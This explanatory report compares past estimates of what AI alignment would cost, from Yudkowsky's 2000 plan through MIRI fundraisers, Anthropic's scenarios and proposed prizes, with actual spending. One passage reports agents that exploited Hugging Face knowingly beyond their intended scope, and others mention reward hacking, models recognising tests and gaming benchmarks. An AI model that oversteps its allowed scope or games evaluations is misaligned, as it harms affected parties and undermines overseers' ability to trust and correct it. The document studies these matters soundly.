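# How past estimates of what alignment would cost compare with what was actually spent

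## What it means to estimate the cost of alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue the aims its makers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The first organisation devoted to the problem, the Singularity Institute, was founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Since 2000, researchers and companies have estimated, with varying precision, how much money, how many people and how many years the work would take. Donors, AI companies and governments have meanwhile paid for a good deal of it, so the estimates can be compared with actual spending.

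Developers instil a language model's aims through training rather than programming them in directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method, people compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Other methods generate the feedback from a set of written principles. Either way, the model has to apply what it learned from a finite set of examples to situations outside its training. Großmann describes two ways this goes wrong. In reward hacking, the model scores well on the training measure without doing what the trainers intended. In goal misgeneralisation, it behaves competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Anyone who estimates the cost of alignment is guessing what it would take to eliminate such failures, or make them tolerably rare, in systems that mostly do not exist yet.

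### Alignment and AI safety as budget headings

AI safety includes alignment as well as evaluation (testing what models can and will do), the prevention of misuse, security and policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts the research into four areas: assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after their release, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. Its priorities include screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA and patching software vulnerabilities faster. Both are sensible things to pay for, but they aren't alignment, because they don't change any model's goals.

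Most published spending figures cover AI safety as a whole, so they are too high as measures of alignment spending. The size of the excess varies from funder to funder.

"Alignment" can also be defined in a way that counts more spending. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a minimal sense in which an AI is aligned if it does what its users want, so aligning it means making it better at carrying out tasks. Under that definition, a company that spends $500 million training a chatbot to follow customers' instructions could count the whole sum as alignment spending. Much of that sum would be ordinary product development under the definition used by people who worry about systems more capable than their makers.

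### Cost to solve, funding request, justified spending

Three different kinds of figure go by the name of "what alignment needs", and people often take one for another.

*Cost to solve* is the total money or labour that someone expects solving alignment to take. The Singularity Institute's early plans come closest to estimating this where they specify a team and a budget for building a "Friendly AI", the institute's term for an advanced AI designed to be benevolent.

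A *funding request* is the amount an organisation asks for to run its next stage of work. When MIRI holds a fundraiser for the coming year's salaries, its target is a year's running costs, and nobody there expects that amount to be enough to solve alignment. Organisations also adjust their requests to what donors seem likely to give, so someone who thinks the whole problem is enormous may still ask for a modest amount.

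*Justified spending* is the amount society should be willing to pay according to a cost-benefit calculation, whatever the work turns out to cost. For example, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios he models. Such a calculation starts from the harm that society would avoid. Similarly, a patient may be willing to pay $50,000 for a cure that turns out to cost $20, or that nobody can make at any price.

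It is easy to confuse how much society should spend on alignment with how much solving it would cost. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a forum post written with AI help by the pseudonymous Impatient_Longtermist, put Jones's result at $290 billion a year or more for the United States and presented it as a shortfall of more than three orders of magnitude (over a thousandfold). That is fair in the sense that, if the benefits are as large as in Jones's model, society is spending too little. But it does not follow that solving alignment would take a thousand times the current spending. Jones's figure depends on how effective the spending is, and so already assumes something about how hard the problem is, which means it can't be used to measure that difficulty.

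Of the three estimates, only cost to solve is a forecast of how hard alignment is. Readers can compare a funding request with what the organisation received and what it did with the money, and a justified-spending figure with what society chose to pay, but neither comparison shows whether anyone misjudged the difficulty of alignment.

### Why there is no final bill

Nobody can yet calculate the error in an estimate of what alignment will cost, because nobody has solved alignment. If a city budgets $200 million for a bridge and ends up paying $300 million, it can calculate that the project ran 50 percent over budget. For alignment, the amount spent so far gives only a lower bound on the total, which could be slightly higher or a thousand times higher. Statisticians call such an observation "censored". In a drug trial, for example, patients who are still alive when the study ends have survived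 at least as long as the study lasted, but the data don't show how much longer they will live.

The bound also holds only for the approach that researchers took. If they spent ten million dollars on an approach that failed, a different one might still have succeeded for that amount or less.

An outside check on one of the leading AI developers provides good recent evidence that the problem is open. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about will probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to exist without the company knowing. According to the limitations section, models may recognise tests more often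 than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

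METR's judgement that the risk is low rests on the models' limited capabilities, so it has to be made again for each generation. If alignment were solved, a reviewer could base the same judgement on the models reliably pursuing the right aims, and it would still hold for stronger models. The review is, by METR's own description, relatively lightweight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though METR says that nothing was redacted and that its conclusions did not change. Such pressure would tend to soften a review, so it gives little reason to discount the criticism that remained.

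Großmann also considers how models behave, citing METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but continued, reasoning that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing the same. This is close to a textbook example of a system that can represent what its makers intend but doesn't act on it.

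How far off a solution might be is a separate question, and informed people disagree widely about it. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the split in a newsletter post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If the problems mainly require operational excellence and people who care about safety, the goal looks achievable for a company like Anthropic, but if they require much more than that, the outlook is grim for everyone. Forecasters on opposite sides of this split could agree on every fact about present models and still give cost estimates that differ by orders of magnitude.

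Success at alignment might be hard to recognise, because there is no equivalent of a bridge's load test. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

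Großmann goes further and argues that alignment can never be completed. Human values conflict, change over time and may shift under the influence of AI itself, so the target is never fixed. Even if it were, computer scientists have proved that no procedure can decide in every case whether a sufficiently expressive system meets a non-trivial alignment property. And systems that are each aligned can still cause harm collectively. On this view alignment, like policing or road maintenance, has an annual cost but no completion date, so it has no "cost to solve". MIRI plainly thinks otherwise, since it calls for a halt to AI development until the problem "has been solved".

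The impossibility results concern the worst case, as Großmann says, and leave open whether engineers could build one particular system in a form that they can check. Programmers have written software with machine-checked proofs of correctness, although no general method can verify every program. The argument about shifting values is harder to answer, but it applies mostly to broad definitions of the goal. If a forecaster meant something narrower, such as a system that reliably accepts correction from its operators, people could in principle reach that goal. It therefore makes sense to judge each estimate by the definition of success its author had in mind.

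### Scoring a forecast while the problem is open

Some estimates can be shown to be wrong before the total cost of alignment is known. The test has to compare each estimate with spending on the work it described. If people have spent more than the estimate on that work without success, the estimate was too low. If they have spent less, it is untested. It is also untested if it depended on a condition that never held, however much they spent.

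Suppose that in 2008 a laboratory estimates that its research programme will solve alignment for $3 million. By 2020 it has spent $9 million on the programme, and alignment is still unsolved. The estimate was too low by a factor of at least three, but the true factor could be four or four thousand, and no one can narrow it down from the laboratory's accounts.

Now suppose that in 2018 a second group estimates that its plan will cost $2 billion. Donors give it $150 million, which it spends without succeeding. Because that is only 7.5 percent of what the group said it needed, the estimate remains untested and could be far too low or several times too high.

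A third group says that $10 million would be enough "given the right team", by which it means ten researchers with a record of original results in mathematics. It spends $25 million but hires only four such people. Although the group has spent more than it estimated, the estimate is still untested because the group never had the team it assumed.

Calling an estimate untested because its condition was not met is generous and open to abuse, since after any failure someone can say that the team was not the right one. So a condition should count only if the forecaster stated it beforehand and an outsider can tell whether it held without looking at the result. "Ten researchers with a record of original results" can be checked this way, but "people good enough to solve it" cannot, because any failure could be blamed on the people not being good enough. An estimate with a condition of the second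 sort is closer to unfalsifiable than to untested, and the forecaster deserves less credit for not having been proved wrong.

The rule is also lopsided because, while the problem remains unsolved, it can show that an estimate was too low but never that it was too high or correct. Any list of scored forecasts will therefore consist of underestimates and untested figures, even if the forecasters as a group were not optimistic. The number of underestimates alone is little evidence of bias. The size of the overruns, and whether forecasters raised their estimates as spending exceeded them, can be better evidence.

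Forecasts of how many years alignment will take also depend on the staff they assume. A forecast of ten years with a staff of fifty has not been shown to be wrong if a staff of six hasn't solved alignment after ten years.

### Counting money and people

This report records spending and commitments separately. A commitment is money that someone has pledged or awarded but not necessarily spent. A donor who announces a five-year grant of $10 million has committed the full amount that day, but the researchers may spend only about $2 million of it in the first year. Some pledges shrink or lapse. An estimate counts as "too low" only if spending exceeds it, because pledged money has not yet paid for any research.

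Sums are in dollars of the year they refer to unless marked as adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices in the United States have nearly doubled since 2000, so adjusting for inflation would roughly double the oldest figures. This could change the comparison when an estimate is close to actual spending, but it hardly matters when the two differ a hundredfold.

Money that passes from one funder to another counts only once. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the largest donor to AI safety, gives some of its money to smaller funds that make their own grants. If it gives $3 million to a fund that then grants all of it to researchers, the two funders' grant records add up to $6 million, but the researchers have received only $3 million.

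Alignment is only part of AI safety, so a complete total of AI safety spending is an upper limit on alignment spending. An estimate above that total is untested, because that much has not been spent on alignment. Determining whether a lower estimate has failed requires a narrower count of the work its author described. If the total leaves out undisclosed company spending, it is no longer a reliable upper limit, and an estimate slightly above it could already have failed.

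Some forecasters gave their figures in people. A *full-time equivalent*, or FTE, is the work of one full-time person, so two researchers on half time make one FTE. A *researcher-year* is one researcher working full time for one year. Ten full-time researchers over three years come to 30 researcher-years, which would cost $6 million at $200,000 each, including office and computing. The conversion depends on the assumed cost per researcher-year, which is much higher for an engineer who trains large models than for a theorist.

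The *binding constraint* is the resource whose increase would raise output most. A laboratory with money for twenty researchers that can find only eight it wants to hire is short of talent, and another donation would change little. If it has forty good applicants and money for eight, the constraint is money. Sometimes the constraint is neither talent nor money. Bengio and colleagues judge that the tools for detecting AI-generated child abuse images mainly lack common standards and adoption, so paying for one more detector would probably do less good than getting companies to use those that exist. Anyone who forecasts in dollars assumes that money is the binding constraint. If the constraint is talent instead, the money can go unspent, leaving the problem unsolved and the estimate untested.

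## Budgets and team sizes in the early plans, 2000 to 2015

The first detailed budget predates the Singularity Institute. In *The Plan to Singularity*, published on 1 January 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) set out what it would take to reach "the Singularity", by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. He proposed that someone found a nonprofit to carry out the plan. He founded the institute with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins later that year, on 27 July according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

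Yudkowsky planned to reach superhuman AI with a "seed AI", a program that starts out less capable than a person but can redesign itself, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again. He considered this urgent because he expected nanotechnology around 2010 or a little earlier, feared that a war using it could wipe out humanity, and wanted superhuman AI to come first. If research continued at its existing pace, he expected AI in about 2020. He had already given 2020 as the most realistic date in a March 1999 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. The plan's target of 2010, or preferably 2005, was therefore a deadline, and he said it was not the most likely date. The money was supposed to bring AI forward by ten years or more.

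### A price for building the AI

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so the plan relied on volunteers and companies for most of the labour. A small paid staff would write Flare, a new programming language, and Aicore, a general framework for AI programs, and release both as open-source software. Companies would adopt the software because it made programming cheaper, and an industry would grow up around it. The institute would draw on all this to build the seed AI, which Yudkowsky named Elisson.

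The sums in the plan therefore cover only what the institute would spend. If a software company had spent $50 million improving Aicore for its own customers, that money would have helped produce the seed AI without appearing in the institute's budget.

Yudkowsky's most specific figures were for starting the project, and his message announcing the plan described it as estimating "how much it will cost to get started". He wanted about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available so that the project could last at least three years. That would support two developers, one on Flare and himself on Aicore, which comes to $50,000 per developer per year with everything included. He would have launched with $30,000 and hoped to attract more. If he had no money at all, he knew of three potential part-time volunteers.

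For the later stages he gave only orders of magnitude:

| Funding | What it would pay for | How far he thought it would get |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers on one or two projects | The first few years of Flare and Aicore |
| $10 million | Development teams, professional writers, at least one paid evangelist, central offices | As far along both projects as necessary, given indefinite time, plus at least a minimal start on Elisson |
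| $100 million to $1 billion, or more | Full research on Elisson, supporting work in cognitive science, publicity on a large scale, a small nanotechnology laboratory | The Singularity, perhaps before the nanotechnology deadline |

It isn't clear whether Yudkowsky's budget tiers are annual figures or totals. He compared the lowest tier to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology charity that spent $404,000 in 1997, which suggests annual budgets. But he also imagined the internet entrepreneur Marc Andreessen handing over $10 million, which sounds like a single gift. Over a ten-year project, the two readings differ by a factor of ten. The top tier also includes work that has little to do with AI research, such as early designs for space stations where some people might survive a nanotechnological war.

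He expected to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people after a large donation or grant, including some publicists and a few researchers. He thought a staff of that size might not be enough to reach the Singularity by 2005 or 2010, but could probably get there with unlimited time. The plan therefore contains two estimates of the cost to solve: a couple of dozen people for an unstated number of years, or $100 million to $1 billion for a chance of finishing by about 2010. Unlike the second, the first estimate has no deadline, so it can never turn out wrong.

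Yudkowsky warned that the sums were "guesstimates, even with respect to the order of magnitude". He had found it hard to get real data on what nonprofits cost to run and asked readers to correct him. He also called all the development times "wild guesses". He allowed about four years for Aicore to gain a substantial number of users and six years for the rest of the work. The six years seem to be the time that remained before 2010 rather than an estimate of how long the work would take.

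Yudkowsky's plan also required "extraordinary brilliance" in places, which he said could not be helped and hoped to supply himself. He quoted a joke by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky hoped that another 0.3 Manhattan Projects would be enough, together with one person of the stature of Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, so three tenths of it would have cost several billion dollars at 2000 prices. The joke should not be read as a budget estimate, but that amount is far above the $100 million at which the tier begins.

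### A falling estimate

Within months of the institute's founding, Yudkowsky thought the job would be cheaper. In a note he added to the plan, he called much of it obsolete. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, and that better understanding of the problem might make it possible to finish with fewer resources. He kept the original strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he now expected.

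The clearest figure for the whole job dates from September 2000, when Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the seed AI project to cost less, from start to finish, than a typical major corporation's Y2K projects, which repaired software that stored years as two digits. Very large American companies reported Y2K budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars, and many others spent tens of millions. His comparison therefore implies a rough ceiling of anywhere from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

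On 24 September, Yudkowsky corrected this in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (2000), writing that he "could be big-time wrong about this" and that "expect" was probably too strong a word for something he only visualised. The better he understood AI, the fewer resources he pictured using, but for all he knew that amount would start to rise "thirty seconds after the project actually initiates".

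By January 2001 the imagined project was smaller still. In another mailing-list thread, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once pictured the whole human race networking its computers to build a seed AI, but had since worked out how to build it himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. Samantha Atkins, another list member, had asked him, "Where is the funding and staffing plan?"

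In about a year, the estimate went from an industry, with perhaps a billion dollars for the institute at its centre, to a private team that would cost less than a software repair. No one had built any part of the system in the meantime. The estimate fell because of thinking about the design, before any construction could reveal the problems that make projects expensive. Better understanding can justify a lower estimate, but Yudkowsky had named the main danger himself, and the hedge in his September message deserves at least as much weight as the comparison it qualified.

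### How much of this was the price of safety

All of these figures are for building the AI. To compare them with later spending on alignment, readers need to know whether making the AI safe was a separate job.

Yudkowsky's January 2000 plan included some safety precautions as features of the software, but gave this work no budget or staff of its own. The second version of Aicore would need an interim set of goals in case it began to improve itself unexpectedly, and the third would need a safe and fairly complete goal system, with almost all the precautions suitable for a real AI. Yudkowsky worried more about interference, and imagined a nervous board of directors demanding "unworkable Asimov Laws" just as the seed AI was ready to run. Because he thought the alternative to a Singularity was destruction by nanotechnology, he wrote of the kind of Singularity humanity might get, "I don't think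 we can afford to be picky, at all".

Eighteen months later, safety had become a subject in its own right. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a long technical text on the features an AI would need to be benevolent and the ways its psychology might differ from a human's. In an announcement from around the same period, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky listed seed AI and Friendly AI as distinct subjects of the institute's work and said it was starting to promote Friendly AI to others in the field. Promoting it to others only makes sense if the ideas about safety could be separated, at least partly, from the institute's own design.

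However, the institute still meant to build the whole AI. The note that Yudkowsky added to the plan, which was still in place in April 2001, describes a private team designing the seed AI and doesn't mention a separate group to make it safe. This makes the early figures hard to compare with modern ones. Suppose a company today spends $1 billion training a model and $50 million aligning it. A forecast from 2000 could reasonably be compared with the $50 million spent on alignment, or with the full $1.05 billion, because the forecast covered building the whole AI. The full amount is closer to what Yudkowsky was estimating, but most people who ask what alignment costs now have the $50 million in mind.

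### "Several million dollars per year"

Ten years later the institute was still small. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and other staff. His record is a set of notes that Murray and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, then corrected, so the wording is approximate.

The institute was spending about $500,000 a year. It had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, Willey about $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000, for a total of about $226,000. A programme for visiting fellows cost another $15,000 a month, or $180,000 over a full year.

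Only part of the $500,000 paid for work on Friendly AI, so counting all of it as a year of alignment spending would be an overestimate. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into books. Vassar was planning a panel of experts to interpret research on subjects like nutrition. Salamon and a colleague, Carl Shulman, were trying to publish the institute's ideas in academic journals. The fellows divided their time between modelling friendliness and questions such as why humans have seen no sign of aliens.

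When Karnofsky asked whether much more money would allow the institute to expand, its staff said they had no immediate plans for more funding. They were still laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI. Once they had the right groundwork and team, that project "could cost several million dollars per year".

The figure of $3 million a year comes without a duration or team size. It would employ 15 people at $200,000 per researcher-year, or 37 at Yudkowsky's own salary with no other costs. The project would cost $30 million over ten years and $120 million over forty, so the annual rate alone is a poor guide to the total cost of solving the problem.

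It is hard to check from outside whether either condition, the right groundwork or the right team, has been met. In the interview, Karnofsky said he had little sense of whether the institute had the right people for what it was attempting, and that he wanted to see achievements that were hard to fake, such as patents, publications or commercial products. The staff replied that they had often changed direction. Flare, for example, might have been an impressive achievement, but Yudkowsky had decided that a programming language was the wrong problem to solve. The 2000 plan had recommended starting with Flare because it was the easiest and most conventional project.

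### Two more researchers

Six months after the interview, the Singularity Institute did have plans for more money. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011), which it updated that August, describes two levels of funding. If donations stayed as they were, Yudkowsky would finish his books and return to research on Friendly AI, and the institute would invite four to eight more associates to join its research programme. If annual fundraising grew by $500,000 and stayed at that level, the institute would hire two full-time researchers. It would also run a two-week summer programme for mathematically gifted young people, offer large prizes for solving important problems, bring in professors on sabbatical and hold workshops.

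According to figures in the interview, another $500,000 a year would have doubled the institute's budget. In 2000, Yudkowsky imagined an organisation with a billion dollars and a nanotechnology laboratory in the basement. In 2011, the institute's management wanted lines of credit to get through the "recurring cash-flow pinches" of making payroll.

The strategic plan gives no total for Friendly AI, perhaps because it was hard to estimate the cost of the research before anyone had written down the problems. The plan's first research task is to clarify what the open problems are, and its second is to find people who can solve them. The figure of "several million dollars per year" from six months earlier therefore looks more like a guess at the running costs of a medium-sized laboratory than a sum worked out from a list of tasks.

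### Hiring people who might not exist

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who succeeded Vassar as head of the institute, wrote a series of posts titled *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*. One of them, *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (Muehlhauser, 2012), describes the people a Friendly AI project would need but does not estimate how many it would need or what they would cost.

Muehlhauser thought the researchers would have to be about as good at mathematics as a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, because the project would require a great deal of new mathematics. He also wanted them to be altruistic, hard-working and unusually rational. They had to be trustworthy because most of the work would concern AI designs that could be dangerous if handled carelessly, and deeply committed because Google or a hedge fund might otherwise hire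 them and gain everything they knew. He called such people "superhero mathematicians" and thought the number on Earth who already qualified "may be very close to 0".

The institute would have to produce the researchers it needed. Muehlhauser's rough plan was to find people with the mathematical ability, teach them about AI risk and rationality, focus on the few who became committed, choose the most trustworthy and determined of those, and try them out for three months. He noted that every step would cost money.

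One reader of the post calculated that relying on Olympiad medallists would yield fewer than 500 candidates a year, many of whom companies were already trying to recruit. (A former gold medallist replied that no one had contacted him about such a job in twenty years.) Another reader said that recruits found at school would need five to ten more years of study before they could do even basic research, and someone else reasonably answered that those years would be a chance to interest the students in the subject. If that estimate is right, a team recruited this way in 2012 would have started work between 2017 and 2022.

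Outsiders could check whether a recruit had an Olympiad medal but not whether the recruit was "robustly altruistic", so the institute would have had an excuse if its team failed. Muehlhauser didn't make that excuse in advance. He openly said it was not obvious that a Friendly AI team at the institute was the right way to win, and he defended the plan partly by arguing that a stronger organisation and more talented people would be useful whatever happened.

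### The 2013 strategy conversation

In October 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, held a long discussion of its strategy with some of its critics, and MIRI (2014) published the transcript. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spoke for MIRI, and the critics were the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, Karnofsky, and Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic. No one mentioned a budget or a team size for Friendly AI, even though one of the participants was a charity evaluator. Yudkowsky described the strategy as bringing together people who could map out the theoretical problems and finding "enough money to fund them". The only large sum mentioned, $100 million, was what a government might conceivably give to AI.

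Estimates in years are more common, but they are easy to misread. Asked whether someone could build an "oracle" that answers questions without having goals of its own, Yudkowsky said that it might be possible but would take about 50 years more work than a Friendly AI, for which he gave no figure. When Amodei remarked that this did not sound too hard for a hundred-year project, Yudkowsky replied, "I usually figure 200", meaning that humanity could do almost anything in two centuries. This was hardly a forecast, since his example was a superintelligence that doesn't believe there is a number between 16 and 18.

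In the conversation, Yudkowsky expected about 10 percent of the work to be getting the AI's goals right, or more precisely, specifying a higher-level rule from which the AI would work out what to value. The other 90 percent would be building the rest of the AI so rigorously that those goals survived as it modified itself. This is closer to a separate figure for safety than anything in the earlier documents, but it depends on what counts as safety. Safety was a tenth of the work if it means only choosing the goals, but it could be most of the work if it includes everything an ordinary AI developer would not have bothered to do, since Yudkowsky thought that someone who had already built an AI by ordinary methods probably couldn't add safety afterwards. Steinhardt disagreed. He thought that the more technical research was done beforehand, the later in the process developers could add safety.

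Yudkowsky also thought the problem was very hard to split into parts that other people could work on. He and Steinhardt discussed the Löbian obstacle, a puzzle about how an AI can trust a successor that reasons the same way it does. Yudkowsky valued it mainly because it was well defined enough to hand to someone else, not because he thought it was necessarily a major obstacle to AI. Stating it clearly had been perhaps half the work of solving it, and he expected to do 80 percent of the work on other problems himself before anyone else could do the rest. If he was right, money for more researchers would have achieved little at first, because they would have had few well-defined problems to work on. Amodei disagreed. He thought a plain explanation of the problem and why it mattered would be enough for capable people to start working on it.

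Karnofsky thought that Friendly AI was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he trained himself, and that it needed a large, decentralised community of brilliant academics, like the field of string theory. Muehlhauser called it "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a nonprofit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an unsafe one. Yudkowsky answered that he could not picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI and yet nobody had built an unfriendly one five years earlier. His preference for a small team therefore came partly from a fear of leaks, so it is weaker evidence than it seems of how much labour he thought the problem required.

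He said the whole project could be much easier than he expected if AI's inner workings turned out to be transparent. Amodei thought this was the centre of their disagreement. Two people who agreed about everything else could still estimate very different costs if only one of them expected to be able to read an AI's reasoning.

### What a fundraising target can tell us

MIRI's summer 2015 fundraiser had five targets: $250,000, $500,000, $1.5 million, $3 million and $6 million. The first would keep existing work going and add one to three researchers. The second would pay for about ten core researchers. At $1.5 million MIRI planned to recruit mathematicians from around the world, at $3 million to strengthen its basic operations, and at $6 million to pursue other approaches to alignment alongside its own. In 2011 the institute's staff had thought that several million dollars a year could fund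 a project to build a Friendly AI. In 2015 MIRI planned to spend a similar sum on a broader research programme, and did not suggest that this would be enough to build one.

These targets are funding requests, and so are the two levels in the 2011 strategic plan. Much of the 2000 plan was also an appeal to donors, since Yudkowsky hoped it would attract "at least one donor wealthy enough that we simply don't have to worry". Such documents are good evidence of what an organisation wanted to do next and how many people it thought it could use, but much weaker evidence of what solving alignment would cost. Yudkowsky said in 2000 that the institute's stages of growth would depend more on available funding than on time or progress, and his tiers rise in powers of ten that match kinds of donor better than they match pieces of work.

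Fundraising can also bias a cost estimate in either direction. A writer has a reason to make the total look small, because a billion-dollar project may seem hopeless to someone with $10,000 to give, but also a reason to make it look large, because a project that is nearly paid for doesn't need another donor. A reader who doesn't know which reason mattered more to the writer can't correct for the bias.

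None of the documents from 2011 to 2015 gives a total cost for Friendly AI, and this omission is hard to interpret for the same reason. The institute may have had no estimate, kept one private, or thought that any honest range would be too wide to be worth printing. The remarks that deserve most trust are the ones that could only have made fundraising harder, such as when Murray and his colleagues told a charity evaluator that they had no immediate plans for more money, or when Muehlhauser told potential donors that almost nobody alive was qualified for the work.

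## What companies and researchers have said it would take since 2016

By 2015 MIRI was setting fundraising targets without saying how much alignment would cost in total. In 2019 a questioner on a forum asked for a single best guess at what it would have cost, in dollars and "across all human history", to align an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person at most kinds of thinking. The questioner suggested the Manhattan Project as a comparison. It cost $21 billion to $23 billion in 2018 dollars, but only about 3.7 percent of that, or $786 million, paid for research and development.

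The person who replied had no figure. They thought progress at the time depended entirely on getting good people to do conceptual work. They expected that aligning an actual AI would later take a lot of money, but couldn't tell whether it would be more or less than Open Philanthropy had.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to building and running the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. If alignment spending were divided similarly, with far less going to research than to application, an estimate of research costs alone and an estimate of total costs could differ by a factor of almost thirty and both be correct.

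### Billion-dollar prizes

Larger sums appeared in 2022, when people who worried about AI briefly expected to have plenty of money. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was looking for very large projects until the exchange collapsed that November.

*Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a forum post from that period, discussed a suggestion to pay the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, with another $100 million if they proposed a solution that alignment researchers couldn't refute. The fees alone would total $1 billion for 250 researcher-years of work, or $4 million per researcher-year. The person who suggested it expected the researchers to make no progress. The aim was to persuade them, and everyone who asked them afterwards, that the problem was hard. One commenter predicted that the researchers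 would instead each return with a reason for thinking they had solved it, and that nobody could settle the argument because the problem hadn't been specified well enough.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated the cost of a more conventional prize that autumn. The author, who spent about 16 hours on the question and warned readers to expect mistakes, gave a 70 percent confidence interval of $10 million to $2 billion. The upper part of that range came from a $1 billion prize that Karnofsky had discussed, though he had described that sum as largely a placeholder.

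The author also estimated how much work such a prize would attract. By a rough count, people had spent about 3.1 million hours on AI safety since 2000. The Millennium Prizes, seven awards of $1 million each for famous mathematics problems, had attracted perhaps 7 million hours. If an alignment prize attracted one-fortieth as many, it would add 175,000 hours, or about 5 percent of the time already spent on AI safety. A $1 billion prize would then work out to $5,700 per hour, or more than $11 million per researcher-year. The one-fortieth figure was a guess, and the author suspected that a $100 million prize would attract nearly as much work.

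Neither proposal estimates the cost of solving alignment. Rethink Priorities' range is the cost of running a contest, and its lower end covers a pilot in which every entrant fails. A $1 billion prize reflects what a solution would be worth to the sponsor. The author thought the main obstacle was the lack of a question that outsiders could work on, with an answer that judges could recognise and that would be worth a billion dollars.

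In *AGI Ruin*, an essay from June 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody could pay established geniuses from other fields $5 million apiece and expect great alignment work. He argued that most of them had proved themselves in fields where it soon becomes clear whether an idea is good, unlike in alignment.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

AI companies have usually described the difficulty of alignment without giving a dollar figure. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, alignment takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort, which succeeds if enough people work on it. In the pessimistic one, alignment is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic did not assign probabilities to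 the scenarios.

If the optimists are right, alignment costs little extra, because developers already pay for the training that makes a model useful. If the pessimists are right, no amount of spending would solve it, and Anthropic said it would then try to show others that safety techniques don't work, so that institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. The intermediate scenario covers everything in between. It would include both a laboratory needing another $500 million and the world needing to spend $50 billion a year until 2060.

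It is also hard to tell which scenario is real. Anthropic pointed out that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. In a pessimistic scenario, a company could spend modestly, see its models behave well and wrongly conclude that it had budgeted enough.

Traders in *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, a small play-money forecasting market, gave a 56 percent chance that the company would eventually choose the intermediate scenario. They gave 11 percent to the optimistic scenario, 4 percent to the pessimistic one and 29 percent to no such statement before 2030. However, these are odds on what Anthropic will say, and a company that sells advanced AI would find it awkward to announce that nobody should build it.

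### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

In June 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph with a finer scale of how hard AI safety might be. The scale runs from "trivial" to "impossible", with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP marked in between. P versus NP is the unsolved question in computer science of whether every problem whose answer can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Curves above the scale show how likely people with different views think each level of difficulty is.

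The marks are ambiguous. "As hard as the steam engine" could mean that the safety problems resemble those of steam engines, or that solving them would take as much work. Only the second reading is a cost estimate.

A 2026 forum post, *How hard a problem is alignment*, tries to convert the marks into person-years. Steam engines suit this because they worked well for a long time while still exploding and killing people, so a historian can separate the safety work from the rest. The post estimates that this safety work took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over about 200 years, counting materials testing, safety valves, engineering codes and boiler inspection.

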